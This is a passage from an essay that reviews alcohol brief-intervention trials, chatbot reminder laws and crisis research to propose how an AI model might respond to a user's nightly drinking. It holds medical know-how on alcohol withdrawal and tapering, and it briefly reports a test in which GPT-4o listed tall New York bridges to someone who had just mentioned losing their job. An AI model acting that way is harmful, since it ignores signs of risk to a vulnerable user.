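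Many patients didn't register the message. The doctors reported delivering it to 528 of the 531, yet 31% of those who answered the question later said they had received no advice about their drinking, and another 5% weren't sure. Some doctors may have ticked the box without saying anything. But in an earlier pilot study, a researcher gave every patient the message, and only 70% reported receiving it. An assistant's logs have the same weakness as the doctors' tick boxes, since they record that a sentence appeared on the screen, not whether anyone took it in. Poor recall doesn't obviously explain the null result, though. When So and colleagues estimated the effect on patients who recalled the advice, they still found no benefit, although that estimate is very imprecise.

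The message did change what patients said about their intentions. Readiness to change was higher in the clinics that gave it, by 0.21 standard deviations at 12 weeks and 0.16 at 24. At 24 weeks, 17% of patients in those clinics said they were already working on their drinking, compared with 10% of the others. The analysis by So and colleagues wasn't registered in advance and had no starting figures for the comparison group. Someone who argues that a short remark can lead to later change can cite this result, but there was no sign of an effect on how much people drank half a year later.

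An assistant lacks some things these doctors had, such as authority and a next appointment. But the doctors' spoken message was a general verdict with no number in it, and it didn't have to relate to why the patient came, whereas the sentence about wine and sleep answers a question the user has just asked. Nobody knows whether that makes up for the missing authority. Results from other settings are mixed and don't settle the question. So and colleagues cite trials in which ultra-brief interventions reduced drinking among hospital inpatients, and others in emergency departments and the community in which they did not.

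### Five minutes or twenty

If a minute achieves little, a designer might have the assistant say more. *Effectiveness of screening and brief alcohol intervention in primary care (SIPS trial)* (Kaner, Bland and colleagues, 2013) compared three interventions of increasing length among 756 patients in England. The first group heard their screening result and took home a 16-page leaflet. The second also got five minutes of structured advice. The third got all of this and an invitation to return within two weeks for 20 minutes of counselling based on motivational interviewing.

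The main outcome was whether patients scored below 8 on the full AUDIT six months later. The odds of doing so were 0.85 times those of the leaflet group after the advice (confidence interval 0.52 to 1.39) and 0.78 times for patients offered the counselling (0.48 to 1.25). Both figures slightly favour the leaflet, but both confidence intervals include no difference. *Screening and brief alcohol intervention in routine primary care in the UK* (Kaner, Drummond and colleagues, 2012) reports that by 12 months risky drinking had fallen by 17.3% with the leaflet, 12.7% with advice and 19.6% with counselling, again with no significant difference. As in EASY, the larger dose raised readiness. At six months, 45% of the counselling group said they were trying to cut down, compared with 32% of the leaflet group.

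Only 57% of the patients offered counselling returned for it, although they had agreed to take part in a trial and staff had asked them to book the session at their own surgery. A design that saves the main conversation for another day will probably lose a large share of its users.

The SIPS team ran the same comparison with 1,204 patients in nine emergency departments. *The Effectiveness of Alcohol Screening and Brief Intervention in Emergency Departments* also reports no evidence of a difference, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio comparing counselling with the leaflet runs from 0.32 to 4.94. Counselling could have cut the odds of success by about two thirds or multiplied them by nearly five, so the trial provides almost no evidence about dose.

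### Equally effective or equally ineffective

In all three groups of the primary care trial, fewer people were drinking at risky levels by the end. A magazine for British doctors reported that a leaflet was enough. Heather (2014), one of the SIPS researchers, uses that article in *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* as an example of a mistake he had met repeatedly. He objects that failing to find a difference between the doses doesn't show that they are equally good. It also doesn't show that any of them had an effect, because every patient got at least the feedback and the leaflet.

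People in the comparison groups of such trials typically cut their drinking by about a fifth anyway. Heather gives four possible reasons: regression to the mean, taking part in research, changes in drinking across the whole country, and answering questions about alcohol. The SIPS results could therefore mean that the leaflet, the advice and the counselling all helped by about the same amount, or that none of them helped and the patients would have cut down without them. Only a fourth group with no intervention could have shown which explanation was right, but the researchers considered it unethical to identify people as risky drinkers and then offer them nothing.

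EASY adds a version of that missing comparison, because it tested a leaflet and a few words against screening questions alone. Its result makes the second account more believable for the leaflet. However, the Cochrane review found a modest benefit from counselling when trials compared whole conversations with little or nothing. The separate findings that a leaflet is no better than nothing and that counselling is no better than a leaflet therefore don't show that counselling is worthless. Both findings have wide intervals, and they come from different leaflets and countries.

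The same review offers weak evidence that leaflets help reduce drinking. The conversation reduced drinking by 13 g a week in trials where the comparison group got some advice or a leaflet about alcohol, and by 24 g where the comparison group got nothing about alcohol. We would expect this pattern if leaflets had some effect of their own, but the difference between the two figures could easily be chance.

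### Longer still

Kaner and colleagues' Cochrane review also covered extended interventions, defined as more than five sessions or more than 60 minutes in total. Three trials with 552 people compared these with brief interventions. After a year, the difference was 2 g of alcohol a week, with a confidence interval from −42 to 45 g. Extended interventions could therefore be better or worse than brief ones by twice the effect of a brief intervention itself.

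The trials that compared a brief intervention with little or nothing are a better guide, because their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Each extra minute changed the effect by 0.2 g of alcohol a week, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. If that estimate is right, another 20 minutes would change the effect by 4 g a week, or half a UK unit. Trials of simple advice also found larger effects than trials of counselling (33 g against 0.2 g). But newer trials of every kind find smaller effects, and the reviewers saw no evidence of a difference once they allowed for the year of publication.

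These comparisons can't isolate the effect of length, because longer conversations also differ in content. In SIPS, the interventions went from a leaflet to advice to counselling as they got longer. McCambridge (2013), in *Brief intervention content matters*, took the trial as a sign of how little research there is on what these conversations should contain. Five minutes spent answering the user's own questions might help more than 20 minutes of something else, and these trials wouldn't show it.

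The evidence gives no reason for an assistant to lengthen a comment that nobody asked for. The user would also have to read past the longer comment to get to the answer about magnesium, a drawback the trials didn't measure.

### When the question is the dose

Heather's fourth explanation is assessment reactivity, the effect of answering questions on behaviour. It matters for an assistant because the suggested opening ends by asking the user about nights without wine. If questions alone change behaviour, that question may affect the user's drinking more than the fact before it.

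*Can Simply Answering Research Questions Change Behaviour?* (McCambridge and Kypri, 2011) pooled eight trials that randomly assigned people to answer either many questions about their drinking or few or none. Those who answered more questions later reported drinking 13.7 g less alcohol a week. The confidence interval runs from 27.6 g less to a fraction of a gram more, so the result just misses statistical significance. But 13.7 g is about two thirds of the 20 g reduction that the Cochrane review attributes to the whole conversation.

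The effect was clearer among university students (21.8 g), who took part in five of the trials. The three trials with adults in clinics and emergency departments found no significant effect, although the brief interventions in those trials didn't reduce drinking either. Participants reported their own drinking, so being questioned may have changed what they reported more than how much they drank.

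If the effect is real, trials that ask both groups detailed questions underestimate what a brief intervention does, because the comparison group gets part of it. This is why So and colleagues kept the questions in their comparison clinics to a minimum, which makes this problem less likely to explain why EASY found no benefit. A real effect would also mean that asking questions may itself be a simple, inoffensive way to intervene. But one question about sleep is a much smaller intervention than the assessments that McCambridge and Kypri studied, which took between 8 and 30 minutes and required people to count their drinks or describe the trouble that drinking had caused.

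Asking more often doesn't reliably help. *Optimizing internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for alcohol misuse* describes a trial of patients already in treatment at an outpatient clinic. After a year, patients who had short and infrequent follow-up interviews were drinking more than those who had longer or more frequent ones. In *Acceptability, Validity, and Engagement With a Mobile App*, 395 young people were asked repeatedly on their phones about alcohol and cannabis, and their use didn't detectably change. Of those asked, 23% said the questions had changed how they thought about their use, but this group's use followed the same course as everyone else's.

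### Coming back to the subject

A booster is a planned later contact meant to maintain the effect of the first one. The need for one depends on how fast the effect fades, and the evidence on that conflicts. The Cochrane review found almost the same reduction in drinking at six months (22 g a week) as at twelve (20 g). *Brief Alcohol Interventions are Effective through 6 Months* (Mun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) supports an effect only for the first six months. The effect seems to be shorter for students. According to *Examining Emailed Feedback as Boosters After a College Drinking Intervention*, the effect on students' heaviest drinking tends to fade within 27 weeks after an in-person intervention and within 14 weeks after an online one. An assistant's remark is more like an online intervention, if it has any effect at all.

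*Screening and Brief Intervention in the Emergency Department* describes the best-known booster trial, which took place in an American emergency department. Longabaugh and colleagues assigned 539 injured drinkers to standard care, one session of 40 to 60 minutes, or that session plus a return visit 7 to 10 days later. A year later, all three groups reported fewer days of heavy drinking. The group with the return visit also had fewer alcohol-related injuries than the standard care group, and fewer other consequences such as hangovers and lost working hours. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the return visit, because the same people also had the first session. Injuries were also rare, so the injury result depends on a small number of cases.

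Repeated sessions do better than single sessions in reviews that count successes. *Effectiveness of Psychosocial Interventions Targeting Hazardous and Harmful Alcohol Use* reports that in low- and middle-income countries, six of eight interventions with two to six sessions worked, compared with two of seven with a single session. With so few trials, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight even if the number of sessions made no difference. More sessions also usually mean more total minutes. Booster sessions don't guarantee that effects will last. Of the 32 trials that Ho and colleagues reviewed, 17 had planned boosters, typically three, and the effects still often faded after 6 to 12 months.

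Emailed boosters are closest to what an assistant could do, but the evidence on whether they help in the long run is mixed, and people skip them. *Predictors of Booster Engagement Following a Web-Based Brief Intervention for Alcohol Misuse* followed members of the US National Guard after an online programme about drinking. When the three boosters were also online, 44% of people completed them all, compared with 58% when a peer delivered them.

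Everyone in the booster trials had agreed to take part, and the booster continued an earlier conversation. The trials therefore don't support having an assistant repeat a warning about wine to someone who ignored the first one.

People also habituate to repeated warnings, responding less the more often they appear, as they do with any stimulus that has no consequences, such as a ticking clock. It is unknown how quickly users would habituate to an assistant's comments about drinking. Comments that vary with what the user has said should lose their effect more slowly than a fixed notice, but this is a guess. A user who has learned to skip the last line of every reply will also skip it when it mentions something urgent.

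### Notices on a timer

Timed reminders are the clearest example of repetition, and they are the intervention that companies and legislators have adopted for compulsive use of the assistant. They either suggest a break, as ChatGPT does in long sessions, or tell users that they are not talking to a person.

American states have begun to require reminders that a chatbot is not human. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, describes a New York law that requires companion chatbots to state, at least every three hours, that no person is behind the replies and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025, with rules aimed more narrowly at minors. As passed, it requires a notice to minors every three hours that both gives this kind of reminder and suggests a break.

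Showing notices on a fixed schedule avoids the false flags that make triggered comments about attachment hard to justify, but the number a user sees then depends only on timing. Allan Brooks, who spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT about his supposed discovery, could have seen about 100 such notices, more than enough for someone to stop reading them. Someone who uses a companion for ten minutes at a time, twenty times a day, might never see a second one.

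Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, object to the content of the notices. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, which appeared in a journal in February 2026. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know the companion isn't human and become attached anyway, whereas the laws are based on the assumption that people grow attached because they lose sight of this. Some people confide in a chatbot because software won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder might therefore encourage the attachment it is meant to prevent.

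Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminding users a chatbot is artificial could hurt them. Such reminders can sadden people who get comfort from the chatbot, and may make someone with nobody else to talk to feel even lonelier. One participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told the chatbot about feeling sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". At the extreme, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder could strengthen suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its own reality.

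This opinion paper includes no tests of these effects. The two halves of its argument also don't fit together well. If users already know that the companion is software, a reminder gives them no new information, so it is hard to see why it would make them confide more. The claim that a reminder could hurt them is more convincing, because it could bring a painful fact to mind at a bad moment. That harm would depend on timing, which fits the paper's suggestion that reminders may do less damage in less emotional conversations.

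Laestadius limits the claim to people who knowingly choose a chatbot for company. It doesn't cover someone like Alex Taylor, who came to believe a conscious being was inside the software. Telling such a user what the system is would at least address the false belief, although there is no evidence that a recurring notice would weaken it.

Campos-Castillo told Higley that there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, and both researchers want studies of how to word and time them. Break notices are less likely to hurt anyone, but they also lack trial evidence. Where the law leaves developers a choice, a suggestion to take a break is safer than a statement about not being human, and neither should interrupt someone who is describing a crisis.

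### Suggesting a break and taking one

Evidence that breaks help people would not show that notices do, because a user can close a notice and carry on. An experiment from November 2026 used much stronger measures than a notice to keep people off AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device. Those in the two-week group earned $80 if they completed the break.

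Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, half the usual threshold for a small effect. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16. This group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't detectably improve. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked the AI for, such as a recipe.

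The result calls for caution, partly because people knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to stop probably didn't sign up. By the end, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the result remained when the researchers adjusted for this. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, so the experiment is weak evidence about people attached to a companion.

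Even if the benefit is real, it came from a two-week break from the tool, enforced by software and rewarded with money. It seems to have come partly from asking other people for help, which people do little of in the ten minutes after a pop-up. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that support contact between people, and don't recommend abstinence as a remedy. For someone who says they use the assistant too much, offering to block it on days they choose would be closer to what the experiment tested than showing a notice every three hours.

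### A dosing rule for the example user

The rule below covers the nightly half bottle of wine. Signs of immediate danger override it.

| Situation | What the assistant says about drinking | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The user first mentions the wine | One fact and one question, as part of the answer about sleep | EASY suggests expecting little from it. SIPS and the Cochrane review give no reason to make it longer. |
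| The user takes it up | As much as the user asks for, in short turns, on the same day | Trials of digital feedback on drinking, and the 43% of SIPS patients who never came back for counselling |
| The user ignores it | Nothing more in that conversation | Judgement, supported by the studies of resistance |
| The user later mentions drinking again, with something new, such as a larger amount or a failed attempt to stop | One more remark, about the new thing only, and then none unless the user asks | Mostly judgement. The booster trials involved people who had agreed to take part. |
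| The user says it's not the assistant's business | Nothing, unless the user raises the subject and wants to discuss it | Judgement, and respect for the refusal |
| The user makes a plan, such as two nights off | An offer to ask once how it went, about a week later or whenever the user prefers | Weak evidence from booster trials |
| Time passes | Nothing: no scheduled notices about alcohol | No evidence that they help, and a risk of habituation |

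The limit of two unrequested remarks is a guess, since no trial has compared two with one or five. A second remark is worth allowing because the user may have missed the first, as about three in ten of the Japanese patients seem to have done, and because the assistant can address something new instead of repeating itself.

An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations can't count its remarks, so a user who mentions wine in ten chats could get the same comment ten times. Storing a note would solve this, but it would create a hidden health record, which an assistant shouldn't keep. Without memory, the assistant should instead mention the wine only when it bears on what the user is asking. For example, it would comment if the user asked about sleep, but not if they asked for a recipe that goes with red wine.

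## When a short conversation is not enough

The limit of two remarks suits someone who drinks at a hazardous level but shows no sign of dependence. In the earlier exchange, the assistant asked the example user whether they ever felt shaky or sweaty without a drink, and then helped them plan two nights off. Suppose the user had answered, "Most mornings, until I've had a glass." Shaking that stops with a drink is a typical sign of withdrawal. Two nights without alcohol could be dangerous for this user, and the assistant has to say so.

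### Why stopping suddenly can kill

Alcohol reduces brain activity, and the brain of someone who drinks heavily every day adapts by becoming more excitable. When the drinking stops, the brain stays overexcited for days. According to BMJ Best Practice, mild to moderate symptoms usually begin 6 to 12 hours after the last drink and peak after 24 to 36 hours. Seizures tend to come in the first 12 to 24 hours. Withdrawal delirium (delirium tremens), which causes confusion and hallucinations, starts after 48 to 72 hours and peaks at five days. Between 1% and 8% of people who develop it die. Someone who feels a little better on the second evening may think the danger has passed when delirium could still develop.

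The *Harm reduction* chapter of the UK's alcohol treatment guidelines advises staff to explain to dependent drinkers that withdrawal symptoms are a sign of dependence, that stopping suddenly or cutting down too fast can be fatal, and which symptoms call for an ambulance. Staff should also explain that the safest way to stop is medically assisted withdrawal, in which clinicians manage the process with medication, and offer a referral. They should advise people who don't want to stop to keep their drinking steady and space it out evenly.

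For the example user, the assistant could say, "Please don't take those nights off yet. Shaking that goes away when you drink can mean your body depends on alcohol, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Keep to your usual amount for now, and see a doctor in the next few days about cutting down safely. If you have a seizure, get confused or see things that aren't there, call an ambulance."

A model trained to discourage heavy drinking could easily get the third sentence wrong, because that sentence tells a heavy drinker to keep drinking. Half a bottle of wine a night is a small amount to cause withdrawal. The user may be drinking more than they have said, or shaking for another reason, such as anxiety, and a doctor can find out which.

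Clinicians sometimes supervise a gradual reduction without medication. Under the same guidelines, the person first holds their drinking steady for three to seven days, then cuts it by no more than 10% a day. People who are over 65, in poor health or drinking more than 25 units a day may need to go more slowly. For someone on 20 units a day, the first cut is at most 2 units, about one glass of wine, so taking a night off would far exceed the limit.

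An assistant should not turn these figures into a timetable, because the method rests on clinical consensus and is meant for people whom a specialist has assessed. It is generally unsuitable for anyone with severe dependence, epilepsy or a history of withdrawal seizures. Someone also has to watch for symptoms as the person drinks less.

### Brief interventions haven't been shown to work for dependence

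Even if withdrawal were harmless, there would be little reason to expect a short conversation to help this user. *Alcohol screening and brief intervention in primary care* (Saitz, 2010) found 16 trials that compared a brief intervention with none, covering 6,839 patients. Fourteen excluded some or all people with dependence or very heavy drinking. The other two found no benefit, and about 75 of their patients were dependent (35% of 175 in one trial and 58% of 24 in the other).

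Seventy-five people are far too few to show that brief interventions fail for people with alcohol dependence. Saitz claims only that nobody has shown they work. *Management of alcohol use disorder in patients with chronic liver disease*, a later clinical review, calls them "largely not effective" in more severe cases, which is more than these trials can support. The 1977 trial by Edwards and Orford doesn't settle whether they work either. A single session did as well as long treatment, but no group went without help, so both groups might have improved anyway.

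### Getting people into treatment

The trials don't show that brief interventions lead people to treatment, which is how they could still help dependent drinkers. American programmes are built on the assumption that they do, and the whole sequence is called "screening, brief intervention and referral to treatment". *Specialty substance use disorder services following brief alcohol intervention* (2015) pooled nine trials with 1,930 people. Those who had the conversation were 1.08 times as likely to use alcohol services afterwards, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.28. If 10 in 100 people would have gone anyway, about 11 would go after the conversation, and plausibly anywhere from 9 to 13. In the five trials where the intervention included a specific effort at referral, the estimate was the same but less precise.

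Results for drug use are similar. Saitz, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Does screening and brief intervention for drug use in primary care*, looked up the 528 ASPIRE participants in a statewide treatment database. Nearly half had met the criteria for drug dependence in the past year, and all of them, including the comparison group, got information about where to find treatment. Only 14% received treatment within six months. The short interview made no clear difference. Participants given the longer session had 0.45 times the comparison group's odds of receiving treatment, though this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for making two comparisons.

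The most relevant trial for an assistant tested the *Health Evaluation and Referral Assistant*, a web-based program that screened emergency patients, gave them a brief intervention and offered a referral. Of the 97 people who got the program, 14 accepted the referral. Three months later, 13% of the 97 had been in contact with a treatment provider, compared with 11% of the 115 people who didn't get the program. Attempts to quit drinking were less common with the program (an odds ratio of 0.44).

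Some evidence suggests that a short conversation can lead people into treatment, such as the increase among women that Schweer-Collins and colleagues found, but it comes from only three trials. Studies of routine care have had conflicting results. Saitz mentions a well-matched study in which emergency patients who had the conversation were more likely to reach specialist treatment, whereas Williams, Glass and colleagues (2018), in *Documented brief intervention associated with reduced linkage to treatment*, found that American veterans who had it were less likely to. Neither study was randomised, so the results may reflect which patients clinicians chose to talk to.

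Joseph Glass suggests in *Rethinking alcohol interventions in health care* that referral is hard because many people with an alcohol disorder don't believe that they have a problem or need treatment. Others do, but want to stop on their own or aren't ready to quit, and giving either group a phone number doesn't address their reasons for avoiding treatment.

### What makes a referral more likely to work

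*Emergency department screening and interventions for substance use disorders* describes a study in which patients transferred directly from the emergency department to a treatment centre were 30 times as likely to enrol as patients sent home with an indirect referral. The study was observational, and a patient who agrees to go straight to a treatment centre has more or less enrolled already, so the true advantage must be much smaller. The direction of the effect is still consistent with the UK guidelines, which favour referrals where the service is expecting the person.

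An assistant usually can't tell a clinic to expect someone, but it can help with the first step while the user is still there, for example by asking, "Do you want me to write the message to your doctor? You could send it now." Nobody has tested whether this increases the number of users who go, but it removes a task that people put off and that the assistant does well.

Another approach is to ask what is stopping the person from using crisis services. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this in a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support app, with users whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. All were offered crisis services. One group also got a short automated exchange about their reasons for not using them, such as just wanting to chat or feeling that their thoughts were too intense. Among users who answered a follow-up a few hours later, use of crisis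 services was 23% higher in that group. Only about 41% answered, and people who had used the services may have been more likely to reply. The trial is still the best evidence that a few automated sentences can work better than a phone number alone.

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. About a third had nobody available at the time, a third feared being judged, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person wrote that they got frustrated "because it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep.

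Many did something else that helps in a crisis. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" until they could phone their therapist in the morning. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that assistants should prepare users to contact another person. The mental health experts they interviewed suggested, for example, asking whether the user has a person or place to go to tomorrow, or going through the people in the user's life to find one who might be supportive.

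These accounts can't show that the chatbots caused any of this. The participants had chosen to use AI, nearly 80% were satisfied with it, and people whose conversations went very badly are unlikely to have filled in the survey. Only four participants were actively suicidal at the time. The result also doesn't show that helplines are ineffective. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that they reduce immediate risk for people who call, but few people do.

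If users won't contact anyone, a product can offer them a little help on the spot. Ajmani and colleagues describe a single-session intervention, a self-guided exercise that people complete in one sitting. Researchers placed it on the social network Tumblr, where it appeared when users searched for terms such as "self-harm", and it reduced self-hate. That is a useful result, but it falls far short of showing that the exercise reduces suicide attempts. One reason to use single sessions is practical, since the most common number of therapy sessions people attend is one.

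### A ladder of responses

The table matches the response to what the user has written about alcohol. The assistant should use the highest row that fits, even if it hasn't tried the lower ones first.

| Response | Signs in the chat | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Drinks at a party, a joke about needing wine, a character in a novel who drinks | Answers the request |
| A question | "Wine every night" with no amount, in a message about sleep | Asks how much, if the answer would help with the request |
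| A brief intervention | Half a bottle every night, with no sign of dependence | Gives one fact and asks one question |
| An offer of specific help | Shaking or drinking in the morning, failed attempts to cut down, heavy drinking with liver disease or depression | Warns against stopping suddenly if withdrawal is possible, and offers help with contacting a doctor or alcohol service |
| An urgent safety message | A seizure or hallucinations after stopping, someone who can't be woken, a suicide plan, a threat to another person | Gives plain instructions at the start of the reply |

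The fourth row draws on *Identification and brief interventions*, another chapter of the UK guidelines. It allows staff to refer people who score below 20 on AUDIT if they have recently had symptoms of dependence, have a serious alcohol-related condition, or have tried to cut down and failed. So if the example user comes back and reports a failed attempt to stop, the assistant should use the one further remark the dosing rule allows to offer help rather than repeat the fact about sleep.

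Messages that could belong in either the first row or the last are hard to judge. Ajmani and colleagues cite a test in which researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that they had just lost their job, and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. The model listed some. A tourist might ask the same question, but when it comes with news of a job loss, the assistant has good reason to ask about suicide before answering.

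Other risky patterns need different signs. For gambling, borrowing money to win back losses belongs in the fourth row. For growing delusional conviction, going several nights without sleep belongs there too, and the assistant should suggest talking to a doctor or a relative whom the user still trusts. The top row is the same for both patterns as for alcohol.

### When to give plain instructions

Asking permission, reflecting and waiting all depend on the person having time to think. In an emergency, the assistant should use short sentences to tell the user what to do and leave their original request until afterwards.

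Severe alcohol withdrawal is one such emergency. The UK guidelines list the danger signs as severe shaking with very heavy sweating, seizures, hallucinations, confusion about time or place, and poor coordination or unusual eye movements. Confusion, poor coordination or unusual eye movements can indicate Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) that can cause permanent damage. The assistant's first sentence should be "Call an ambulance now", and asking how the user feels about their drinking would waste time.

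Users often ask about an overdose on someone else's behalf, for example, "My friend's had loads and I can't wake him, should I let him sleep it off?" The assistant should say no and tell the user to call an ambulance, put the friend on his side and stay with him. The risk is higher if he has also taken drugs or has recently gone without alcohol. Tolerance falls during a break, so an amount that someone used to handle can be fatal after a few weeks in hospital or prison.

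If a user seems suicidal, the assistant should ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves and whether they have a plan or have already done something to harm themselves. Someone who has taken pills or is about to act needs the emergency number. Someone with suicidal thoughts and no plan should get a crisis line number, but the survey suggests the assistant should also help them think of a person to contact, and not end the conversation after giving the number.

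Danger to others can arise in ordinary situations, such as when a user who has drunk a bottle of wine asks for the quickest route to collect a child from school. The assistant should say, "Don't drive. Ask someone else to collect her, and I'll help you write the message." This applies even if the user feels sober, because daily heavy drinkers may not notice that they are impaired. If a user threatens violence, the assistant should refuse to help with it, tell them to get away from the other person, and direct them to emergency services.

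These instructions apply even if the user has earlier refused to discuss the subject. Suppose a user who shakes in the mornings tells the assistant that their drinking is none of its business, then writes a week later, "Poured it all down the sink, never again." The assistant should still warn them about withdrawal, because they may not know that stopping suddenly is dangerous for them.

### What companies have built

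Most assistants respond to signs that a user may be suicidal by giving the details of a crisis line. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and an international directory elsewhere. Human reviewers look at conversations where someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and may contact the police if the threat is imminent. At the time, OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

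The same post raised the idea of a trusted contact, someone the user chooses in advance and the service can alert in a severe case. Parental alerts work similarly for teenagers. Under the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025, a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the company notifies the parent if trained reviewers think the teenager may be in acute distress.

Both features are closer to a direct referral than a phone number is, because someone else makes the first contact. This could help people who fear being a burden, a fear Ajmani's participants described. A mistake would also do more harm, since another person learns about it. Most flags would be wrong even with a very good detector, so the human review matters a great deal.

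### Minors

For users under 18, the evidence is thinner and the threshold for involving an adult is lower. In its 2025 draft, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening and counselling adolescents about alcohol. It also advised that adolescents shouldn't drink at all, so the weekly guideline the assistant gave the example user is the wrong comparison for a 15-year-old. Saitz lists three emergency department trials in which brief interventions helped adolescents with drug use, in one case by getting more of them into treatment. These trials give some reason for hope, but they took place in hospitals.

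British services treat signs of dependence in a young person as more urgent than in an adult. NICE's *Alcohol-use disorders* reserves hospital admission for acute withdrawal mainly for adults at high risk of seizures or delirium, but separately offers admission to under-16s. NICE's *Treatments for children and young people* describes a specialist mental health appointment for ages 10 to 17, after staff have asked about problems at home and at school. *Specialist alcohol interventions and support for children and young people* says child safeguarding services should also be involved if the young person is dependent.

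An assistant should therefore offer more help to a teenager than to an adult with the same pattern. If an adult drinks every night, the assistant should ask about it, but the same habit in a 15-year-old justifies offering specific help, starting with an adult the teenager trusts. That adult may not be a parent. One of Ajmani's participants, an adult, was in distress about being LGBTQ+ and couldn't tell their family, and an automatic alert to the family could leave a teenager in that position worse off. The assistant should therefore ask who the teenager feels safe talking to, and suggest a school nurse, a doctor or a children's helpline if there is nobody at home.

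## How a well-meant comment can backfire

An assistant can do harm with a single sentence about wine, as well as in more obvious ways such as alerting the wrong relative. The user may defend the habit (resistance) or do more of it (reversal). They may also hide it or leave for a less careful assistant (withdrawal from the conversation), or feel ashamed or upset (distress). Researchers have studied resistance in dozens of experiments but know much less about the other three reactions.

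### Resistance

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, the urge to resist when a freedom is threatened. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, explains that this urge should be stronger the more the freedom matters to the person. A user who has no other way to relax should therefore react more strongly to a remark about wine than one who drinks out of habit. People can restore the freedom directly, by having the drink, or indirectly, by liking the drink more, criticizing whoever sent the message or denying the risk. A transcript mostly shows the indirect ways, as when a user writes "It's half a bottle, not a crate".

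For decades researchers inferred reactance from a message's failure instead of measuring it, which made the theory hard to test. In 2005 Dillard and Shen measured it in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. Participants read a forceful or a mild message, rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them, and wrote down their thoughts. Anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally to reactance, and treating them as one reaction fitted the data best. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people supports this. Rains also found that forceful phrases such as "you must" and "stop the denial" make people feel their freedom is threatened and increase reactance.

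The backfire effect is fairly small. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between forceful language and reactance. Forceful language correlated with anger at 0.21, and anger correlated with persuasion at −0.23. Multiplying these last two correlations gives a rough estimate of −0.05 for the effect of forceful language on persuasion through anger.

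*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and the results varied widely. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but weak, and that the number of forceful features in a message didn't predict how strongly people reacted. Deleting one "must" from a bossy reply may therefore not help much.

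Reactance may also fade before it affects behaviour. Shorey-Fennell and Magnan (2019), in *Reactance to anti-binge drinking messages*, showed forceful or mild messages to 244 young adults who had never been to college. The forceful messages caused more anger and negative thoughts, which affected how much people intended to drink. But the forceful messages had no detectable effect on how much people drank over the next week.

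These experiments could still understate the problem for an assistant. Reynolds-Tylus reports that people prone to reactance are more likely to smoke and to take sexual risks, so the users a designer most wants to reach may be more reactive than average. Participants also read a single message and can't reply, whereas a user can argue with an assistant and the assistant can argue back. The earlier experiments with confrontational counsellors suggest that arguing back is the more dangerous step.

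None of this is a reason to soften the plain instructions that an emergency calls for.

### Does it help to say "it's up to you"?

The obvious remedy is to tell people they are free to ignore the advice. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people. In these experiments, someone made a request, such as for change for the bus, and added "but you are free to accept or refuse". Overall, the phrase moderately increased compliance (Hedges' g = 0.44).

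Most of the experiments were poor, however. Only seven had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. Fillon and colleagues also estimated from the pattern of results that about 6% of such experiments would reach statistical significance, compared with 5% by chance alone.

Health researchers have tested a similar ending, "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Reynolds-Tylus describes three studies. Students felt less threatened by a message about exercise when it ended this way. In a study on recycling, the ending helped only after a forceful message. It made no difference in radio advertisements for organ donation, though it was under ten words long there and over fifty in the other studies. The phrase may partly undo the effect of bossiness, but it adds little to a message that was already polite. An assistant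 can tell the example user that the decision is theirs because that is true, but it shouldn't lecture them first and rely on the phrase to make up for it.

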